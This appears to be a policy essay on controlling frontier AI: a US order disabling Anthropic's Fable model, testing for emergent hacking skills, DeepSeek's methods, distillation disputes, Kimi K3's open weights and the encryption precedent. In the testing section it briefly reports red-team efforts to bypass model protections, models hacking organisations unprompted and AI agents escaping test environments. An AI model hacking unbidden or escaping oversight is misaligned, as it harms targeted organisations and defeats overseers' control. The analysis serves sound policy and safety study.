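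Reactions were mostly hostile. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who could not understand why a government that sold advanced chips to China would bar Britain from American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. But the security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was.

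Many observers also suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but he wanted outside assessment and protection against political favouritism, neither of which the June order included.

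### Two meanings of "emergent"

AI researchers call a skill emergent in two senses. In one, the skill appears suddenly, so that small models score almost nothing on a test and a larger one does well. Scoring can cause part of this effect. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. A model that gets each step right half the time finishes about 0.1% of attempts. At 80% per step it finishes 11%, and at 95% it finishes 60%. Its skill at each step has improved steadily, but its test score seems to leap.

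In the other sense, an emergent skill is one that the developers did not specify in advance, however gradually it developed. This is the sense that matters for a control list, because officials cannot write an entry for a skill that nobody has thought of. If they know which skill they fear, they can test each new model for it and set the limit low enough to leave a margin, even if scores tend to jump.

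When Anthropic previewed the first version of Mythos in April 2026, it wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the ability had followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that the preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

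A uranium centrifuge is different because its makers know what it will do before they build it. An engineer can estimate how much enrichment it will perform from the rotor's length and speed, and an export official can identify it from the drawings. Better bearings do not give a centrifuge a second use. The closest nuclear parallel is Iraq's purchase of unlisted parts, but even there officials knew what the finished equipment was for and could use that to identify the parts.

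The hacking skill was unplanned but foreseeable, since finding a flaw and repairing it take much the same knowledge, and developers had tested models for hacking skills for years. By June everyone involved knew about the skill, and Anthropic had designed Fable's protections with it in mind. The US issued the order in response to a weakness in those protections. A control list written in May could have included the skill, and China's October draft did include AI that finds software flaws. Regulators can therefore add an emergent skill to a list once somebody notices it, and the harm depends on what happens before they do. If the developer hosts the model rather than publishing its weights, it can withdraw the model within hours, as Anthropic did.

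### Testing before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and officials are to write criteria for which models should be tested. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. In July, however, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part. Under that arrangement, a poor test result could in effect trigger an export control.

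Unlike a fixed parameter, such a test can reveal a skill that nobody planned, if someone thinks to look for it. But a low score may only mean that the tester allowed too little time or too few tools.

Fable 5 shows that extensive testing can fail to settle whether a model's protections are adequate. Before launch, the US government, the UK institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to bypass Fable 5's protections, and none found a universal bypass. The government still shut the model down three days after release. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the body Kessler named as the government's assessor, later examined both the new protections and the old ones that had supposedly failed, and considered them extraordinarily strong.

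The testers and the government had never agreed on how serious a bypass had to be before anyone should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparisons with other models are sound, the first criterion would have counted heavily against the June order. A company that drafts the standard for recalling its own models has an interest in making it lenient, so the government would need to set the scores or at least check them.

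Even thorough testing leaves rare failures undetected. If 3,000 independent random attempts to bypass a protection all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A million attempts by the public could still produce up to a thousand successes. Real attackers are likely to succeed more often than random attempts because they learn from their failures and share what works.

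Tests can also miss what a model does without being asked. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes AI agents escaping their testing environments, and reports that the UK institute had since published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5. A hacking exercise measures whether a model can break into a system when told to. Predicting whether it will do so unprompted requires a different test, which can be dangerous if the model is connected to real networks.

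Controls by nationality also reduce the number of people who can test a model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting foreign access includes restricting foreign safety institutes, which weakens the evidence that everyone relies on. The UK institute had helped test Fable's protections before launch, but it did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. Nobody has confirmed the reason, and no export control prevented the testing by then. A government that relies on finding unplanned skills early has good reason to want several independent teams searching for them.

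## DeepSeek, distillation and the spread of methods

Foreigners can get skills like Fable's without Fable itself, contrary to the assumption behind the June order. A rival can train a similar model using published techniques and whatever chips it has, or train one on answers collected from Fable. Neither route requires anything on a control list to cross a border. DeepSeek is the best-documented example of the first route, and American companies have accused DeepSeek and several of its competitors of the second.

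DeepSeek, which belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. It followed in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that R1 was roughly as good as OpenAI's o1. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026.

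### How DeepSeek saved computing power

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's main techniques in enough detail for others to copy them. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which a chip can process about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Language models normally store a large set of numbers for every earlier token so that they can refer back to it. V3 saves memory by storing a compressed version and expanding it when needed.

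DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose slow connections are a particular handicap for a mixture-of-experts model because the model's parts sit on different chips and exchange a lot of data. Another technique avoided most of the delay by scheduling the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a form of reinforcement learning that uses fewer computing resources than the older method, which needs a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going. DeepSeek's method has the model answer each question several times, then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a maths problem, and the 4 right ones earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation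 is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely.

US export rules do not cover published research, and these methods spread both ways between the United States and China. Within days of R1's release, the New York company Hugging Face started a public project to reproduce the model's training. V4 was trained with Muon, an algorithm that Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, published with colleagues in 2024. Moonshot adapted Muon to large models the following year, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both groups.

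V4's main saving is in running the model. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the stored memory per new token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. DeepSeek tested its method of running communication and calculation at the same time on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. It also calculated the connection speed V4-Pro needs for this, and found that a faster connection brings little benefit. The first US chip rule set its limits partly by connection speed, and this kind of work makes such limits less useful.

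### The $5.6 million figure and DeepSeek's chips

Many press reports in January 2025 said that V3 had cost under $6 million. DeepSeek had calculated a figure of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour for 2.788 million chip-hours, the total for 2,048 H800s running for just under two months. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which must have run to tens of millions of dollars. R1's reinforcement learning added little. It used 512 H800s for about 278 hours in total, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), or around a twentieth of V3's chip-hours.

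Even so, V3's training run was very efficient. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, on better chips, and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates that V3's training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and finds that this fits established scaling laws.

V3 also fits the general rate of progress. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, seven times as many as V3. If the operations needed to reach a given level of skill fall threefold each year, they fall 6.8-fold in 21 months. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but not by enough to make chips unimportant.

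DeepSeek had more chips than the 2,048 used in the V3 training run. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the US export controls began, and the R1 paper mentions using A100s for small experiments. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, including H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. But *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) points out that its biggest competitors were building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

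V3 is therefore weaker evidence against export controls than it seemed in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it on chips that were only slightly restricted, so it shows little about how the company would manage without them.

### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens when training becomes cheaper. A developer's money buys a number of operations, which depends on the price of chips, and those operations produce a certain level of performance, which depends on the algorithms:

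performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

An improvement in either has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, so the best-funded developers move further ahead. In Pilz and colleagues' example, a large company is the first to train a model with some new skill, and a mid-sized company does the same after further improvements. By the time an individual can afford it, the large company has moved on to other skills.

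The access effect implies that denying chips only delays a rival from gaining a particular skill. The performance effect is still a reason to deny them, because a developer with fewer chips gains less from each new method. Whether a delay is enough depends on the danger. In a military contest with China, the United States may care mainly about staying ahead, so a lasting lead would be valuable. An American lead matters much less if the fear is that a criminal group will learn to write effective malware. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the delay to build defences, for example by having the strongest models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

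The performance effect also weakens when better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders can't pull ahead. Similarly, a state with a crude nuclear bomb can deter a state with far better ones, which is why nuclear suppliers tried to stop new states from getting any bomb.

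The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods, but leading companies now keep many of theirs secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and training in detail in 2019 but released almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* separates methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of computing power, which would do less for a developer short of chips. Export controls add another inequality, since a Chinese developer can read a new paper the day it appears but may have to wait years for the chips that make training cheaper for everyone else.

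### How quickly a skill gets cheaper

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a threefold reduction each year. Its range of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly reduction between fivefold and less than twofold. More recent estimates go as high as sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty.

The delay for a developer with limited chips follows from a short formula:

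years = ln(operations needed today ÷ operations available) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

Suppose training a model to have a certain skill takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a developer can manage 2 × 10²⁵, about the size of the largest known Chinese training runs. The requirement has to fall fivefold to come within the developer's reach. If it falls threefold a year, this takes ln 5 ÷ ln 3 = 1.46 years, or about 18 months. If it falls sixfold a year, this takes about 11 months. The table also includes two smaller compute budgets, estimated from the active parameters and training tokens that DeepSeek reported.

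| Operations available | Comparable model | Delay at 3x a year | Delay at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | Largest known Chinese runs | 18 months | 11 months |
| 10²⁵ | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 25 months | 15 months |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek V3 | 38 months | 23 months |

Reducing a rival's computing power tenfold therefore delays it by only about two years at the slower rate. Meanwhile, a company that can still use 10²⁶ operations can train a model that would have needed five times as many 18 months earlier, so it stays a factor of five ahead.

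At the slower rate, a government would have to lower its compute threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering the same dangerous skill, and the threshold would apply to more and more ordinary developers.

### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's estimate, based on reasoning tests, was three to six months.

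CAISI estimates one overall ability score for each model from the test questions it got right, accounting for each question's difficulty. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, close to the score of GPT-5, which was released eight months before V4. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, the 460-point gap means V4 Pro would solve it about 7% of the time.

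The choice of tests explains much of the difference between CAISI's and DeepSeek's assessments. On a public set of science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 Pro scored 90%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while V4 Pro and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 41–44%. Developers may train on public questions or very similar ones, and many public tests are now too easy to separate strong models. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible, although it is an American agency evaluating a Chinese competitor.

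The UK AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That estimate comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer on exercises that take many steps. The institute placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a lag of five to eight months, close to CAISI's result.

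Some of the disagreement is only about how to count the gap. The UK institute and CAISI both matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The UK institute counted 4.3 months between the two models' releases, while The National Law Review described CAISI's match as a gap of about six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared to close the gap with American models in July 2026. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, where users vote on models' answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to a CAISI evaluation reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI based its cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the score is quite uncertain. Still, votes on how a web page looks measure something very different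 from the ability to break into a computer.

All these comparisons use publicly available models. American companies sometimes hold back their best models for months, so the gap between the best models the two countries' developers have internally is probably wider.

Even so, most of the measured lags are shorter than the 11 to 18 months in the example above. Algorithms may be improving faster than estimated, or Chinese companies may have more computing power than outsiders know. The leading American models may also have used fewer operations than the example assumes. American companies prefer the explanation that competitors have been learning from the American models.

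### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from answers supplied by a teacher model. The teacher's developer has already done the expensive work of finding which lines of reasoning succeed.

AI companies routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then distilling them into one model. Because DeepSeek had the specialists' full calculations, it could use them to correct the combined model at every token. An outsider using a hosted model gets only finished text, usually without the model's full reasoning, which American companies hide partly to make distillation harder.

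Distillation requires little text. For R1, DeepSeek assembled about 805,000 example answers averaging some 5,400 tokens each, mostly with its own models. That comes to 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text in V3's main training run. OpenAI charged $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, so that much text would cost less than $20,000. A stronger teacher model would cost more, but probably not enough to deter a company that trains frontier models.

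Distillation can also happen without anyone intending it. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs at that stage of training.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to members of Congress. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. By September Anthropic had counted close to 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns.

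The White House made its own accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot released K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned Nvidia Blackwell chips and used more of them in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He objected to covert distillation, not to distillation in general. The administration was defending open-weight models that same week (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

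Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. The dates give this some support. Fable was publicly available for only about 18 days before K3's release, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. A model of K3's size takes months to train, so Fable could have contributed only to the last stage. But Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models for much longer, which Kratsios's claim about Fable would not cover.

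The Decoder pointed out that K3's weakness at hacking fits the accusation. Fable's classifiers block most requests that look like hacking, so a student model trained on its answers would get few examples of hacking. But K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot never trained it for that.

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is a widely accepted technique and that Washington has turned a commercial dispute into a national security issue. American companies are also in a weak position to complain about copying. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over pirated books. The better argument against covert distillation is that it breaks the terms customers accept and gets around controls meant to keep certain capabilities from certain countries.

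### Foreign subsidiaries

Chinese companies do not always need fake accounts to use American models. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of military-linked Chinese firms, but the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases. As of July, no export rule stopped an American company from selling these subsidiaries access to its models.

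Each American company sets its own access policy. Google allows use of its models in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI blocks mainland China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. In June it suspended customers connected with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned from China, wherever they are based.

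A buyer refused by one company can therefore try the next. Moonshot appears to have done so, since a Reuters source quoted in *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026) says it began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their protections. Nuclear suppliers dealt with the same problem by telling one another about refused sales. Fudan University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation, which could work the same way if they use it to share the names of suspect customers.

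The Atlantic Council compares the problem to the spyware trade, where companies have opened subsidiaries abroad to escape their own governments' export controls, as the Israeli company QuaDream did to reach European customers. The think tank recommends requiring resellers and business customers to disclose who ultimately owns them, and tracking the people who run restricted companies, since they often reappear under a new company name. Stricter checks would also affect ordinary foreign firms, including the many in Singapore.

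### Signs of delay in late 2026

By November there was some evidence that protections against distillation were slowing Chinese companies. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next large model, GLM-5.5, partly because of those protections, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The US rule on renting chips abroad took effect only on 19 November, so it is very unlikely to have caused that delay, but it could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power.

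These claims come from unnamed people close to the companies, so they need some caution, but they fit what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects limits on distillation to affect the later stages of training first, and so the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on chips would do more harm to the long initial runs behind a new flagship. Denying both may work better than denying either alone, because a developer that cannot copy a stronger model has to do more of the training itself.

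Chinese chips might fill part of the gap. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of V4 models on Huawei hardware. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be the critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

### The nuclear precedent for spreading designs

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb also spread despite efforts to keep it secret. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a uranium enrichment plant in the Netherlands. His network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also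 gave Libya plans for a bomb.

Fissile material stayed scarce, however. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kg of enriched uranium, and a more advanced design could use perhaps a third of that, but physics sets a minimum that no published method can lower. Nobody has yet found such a minimum for the computing power needed to produce a given AI skill.

Distillation has a looser nuclear parallel. A country that runs a reactor ends up with spent fuel, which contains plutonium, the material India used in its 1974 nuclear test. Russia therefore takes back the spent fuel from the power reactor it built in Iran. An AI company can't take back the answers a customer has saved, so it has to find out who the customer is before sending them.

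## Open-weight releases and the encryption precedent

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses the model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, less than two weeks after it began selling hosted access. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot acknowledged that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but no developer had published the weights of a model that large before.

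### Where the K3 file went

The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that day. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them as 4-bit numbers to keep the file small. The file fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a user with a gigabit connection can download it in about three and a half hours.

Running K3 is much harder. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. The cloud company Hyperstack (2026) got K3 working on 32 older H100s, which it rents out together for $64 an hour. That comes to about $46,000 for a month of non-stop use, but only about $3,000 for a weekend. Those 32 chips have about 4% of the 12 million TPP at which the US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies takes effect.

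Most users do not need their own chips to use K3. By Willison's count, seven companies were already selling hosted access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported three days later that Microsoft's cloud customers could use it too. Amazon followed in September and shares the revenue with Moonshot, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*. Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue. This lets Moonshot charge a company like Amazon, but a criminal with a copy of the model would ignore the licence.

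Outsiders also began changing how K3 runs as soon as it was released. That day, the company Inferact published a small companion model that guesses K3's next few words for K3 to check, which roughly tripled K3's speed for a single user. An independent programmer rewrote part of Moonshot's code to run faster on H100s, and vLLM tested and adopted his changes within a day. These changes made K3 faster without altering its behaviour. Fine-tuning a model this large is expensive, so altered versions of K3 will probably appear more slowly than versions of smaller models. In September 2025, models adapted from Chinese ones made up 63% of all new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

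The release may have done little harm by itself, because K3 is weak at hacking. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never ran code of its choice in the American and British institutes' 41-task test, which uses known flaws in the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. But K3's model protections did not stop it from trying, so the public was relying on its lack of skill. Import AI relays the British institute's warning that defenders have only a short time to prepare before models without such protections give people today's best hacking skills.

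### Why nobody can recall it

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the government's letter in June. Moonshot could delete K3 from Hugging Face, but cloud companies and their customers would still have the copies they have already made. If somebody finds a dangerous skill in K3 next year, Moonshot can correct the next model, but existing copies of K3 will still have that skill.

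Governments can sometimes recover nuclear material. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee, which left less for anyone to steal. By contrast, destroying one copy of a model's weights achieves nothing if another survives, because anyone with a copy can easily make more.

A partial restriction did little to contain an earlier release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta sent legal notices to people who shared them, with little effect. By mid-March a programmer had made the smallest version run on a laptop, and a Stanford group had fine-tuned it to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta released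 the next version, Llama 2, openly that July. LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards, so the leak did little direct damage.

### Published technology in US export law

US export regulations do not apply to software and technology that their owner has published. Publishing means making them available to anyone without restrictions on passing them on, for example by posting a file on a public website. The exemption covers the control list and most end-use controls, so an American company can share published weights with a foreign laboratory even when sharing them would otherwise require a licence. The developer does not need permission to publish. Entry 4E091 and China's draft list kept the same exemption.

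Nuclear suppliers' export controls also exempt technology in the public domain. But someone who finds a centrifuge drawing in a library still has to build the centrifuge and obtain uranium, whereas published model weights are the finished product.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, September 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still help only at the right chokepoints. K3 suggests where these might be. A government can act before publication, when the developer still has the only copies. Afterwards it can restrict the chips people need to run a large model, or impose obligations on the companies that host it. The chip and hosting controls would mainly limit large-scale use. They could make it hard for a company to offer K3 to millions of people, but would do little about one group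 that rents 32 old chips for a weekend. They also become less effective as developers fit the same capabilities into smaller models.

Two nonproliferation researchers had already reached a more radical conclusion after DeepSeek's releases. Pan and Cheng (2025) argued in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that an approach based on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough, because nobody can detect misuse of a model that runs on the user's own hardware. They proposed a global tax on AI products, set by how much each could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The tax would give developers a reason to build in protections or keep the most dangerous models closed, and they could reduce it by funding nonproliferation work.

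Pan and Cheng admit that nobody can yet measure that risk precisely. K3's developer is also in Beijing, so the Chinese government would have to agree to collect the tax. Still, the tax would put the cost on the developer while it is still deciding whether to publish.

### Encryption as a munition

The United States once tried to stop the spread of another kind of software, encryption, which turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. After the Second World War, its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. The government put strong encryption on the Munitions List with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

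By the early 1990s software companies wanted to sell encryption to ordinary customers worldwide. The government let them export simple products if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using idle computers.

Strong encryption left the United States despite export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Customs investigators spent three years examining whether he had exported a munition without a licence, then closed the case without charges. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not restrict the export of printed books. Volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version of the program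 by scanning more than 6,000 printed pages.

K3's weights would fill roughly a billion pages, so nobody will export a frontier model that way.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is speech, which the First Amendment protects, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens. A district court agreed in 1996, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein's victory never became binding precedent.

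The government loosened its controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. From January 2000 companies could sell consumer products with keys of any length abroad after a one-time review, and anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government.

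When Commerce took over these controls in 1996, it excluded encryption software from the exemption for published technology. An American who put encryption code on a website was therefore exporting it, even though the same code printed in a book was exempt. BIS could try the same exclusion for model weights, but the strict encryption rule lasted only about three years.

### How far the precedent transfers

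The encryption controls failed partly for reasons that apply to AI. People could copy the software across borders for free, foreign programmers made their own versions, and American companies lost sales to them. Banks and shops needed encryption for ordinary business, so controls aimed at spies and criminals affected millions of harmless customers.

The controls also did lasting damage to people they were not aimed at. To comply, companies built deliberately weak encryption into their products, and some web servers still accepted it long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use the old export-grade keys and then break those keys.

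The encryption precedent fits AI poorly in other respects. A single student could write strong encryption software, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and perhaps a dozen organisations have done it. Governments therefore have far fewer publishers to persuade or regulate than they did in the 1990s.

Encryption and AI models also differ in the harm they can do. Encryption mainly protects the person using it. It also helps criminals hide and has cost police and intelligence agencies access to some messages, but nobody can shut down a hospital with encryption alone. An AI model that finds and exploits software flaws can be used directly against someone who never chose to use it. If a future open model could reliably guide a novice in making a pathogen, the public's interest in restricting it would be much stronger than its interest in restricting PGP. The encryption precedent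 is therefore good evidence that controls on published software leak, but only weak evidence that society could tolerate such leaks with AI models.

### Whether weights are speech

Any American rule against publishing weights would probably bring Bernstein's argument back to court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

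Bernstein's case only partly helps publishers of weights. The appeals judges reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and they expressly did not rule on compiled code, which in practice only machines read. Weights look more like compiled code, since nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and learn what the developer meant. However, researchers do study weights to understand how models work, and a company that chooses how its model answers is making choices about expression.

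Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate them. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the law was aimed at what the program did. Courts could uphold a ban on publishing weights that enable attacks for the same reason.

The Bernstein judges also explained what an acceptable licensing system would need, which makes Vagle's advice more concrete. Officials must decide within a short fixed time, an applicant must get a prompt court ruling, and the government must go to court and prove its case. Entry 4E091 exempted publication, so it never faced this test. A rule modeled on the June letter to Anthropic, which had no deadline and little explanation, would probably fail it. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights when it acts in China, but American companies that want to receive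 and share its models do.

### Protecting unpublished weights

Controls on publishing a model's weights are useless if someone can steal the weights first. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
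|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

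RAND thought that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would take years and help from national-security agencies. Its recommendations include storing weights in a few closely watched places, limiting which employees can copy them, and running them on hardware that keeps them encrypted during use.

Nuclear operators already match security to the material they hold. IAEA guidance on physical protection sorts nuclear material into categories by how useful it would be to a bomb maker. The strictest category starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. RAND's security levels for AI model weights are based instead on the capability of the thief they are meant to stop, so officials still have to decide which models need which level.

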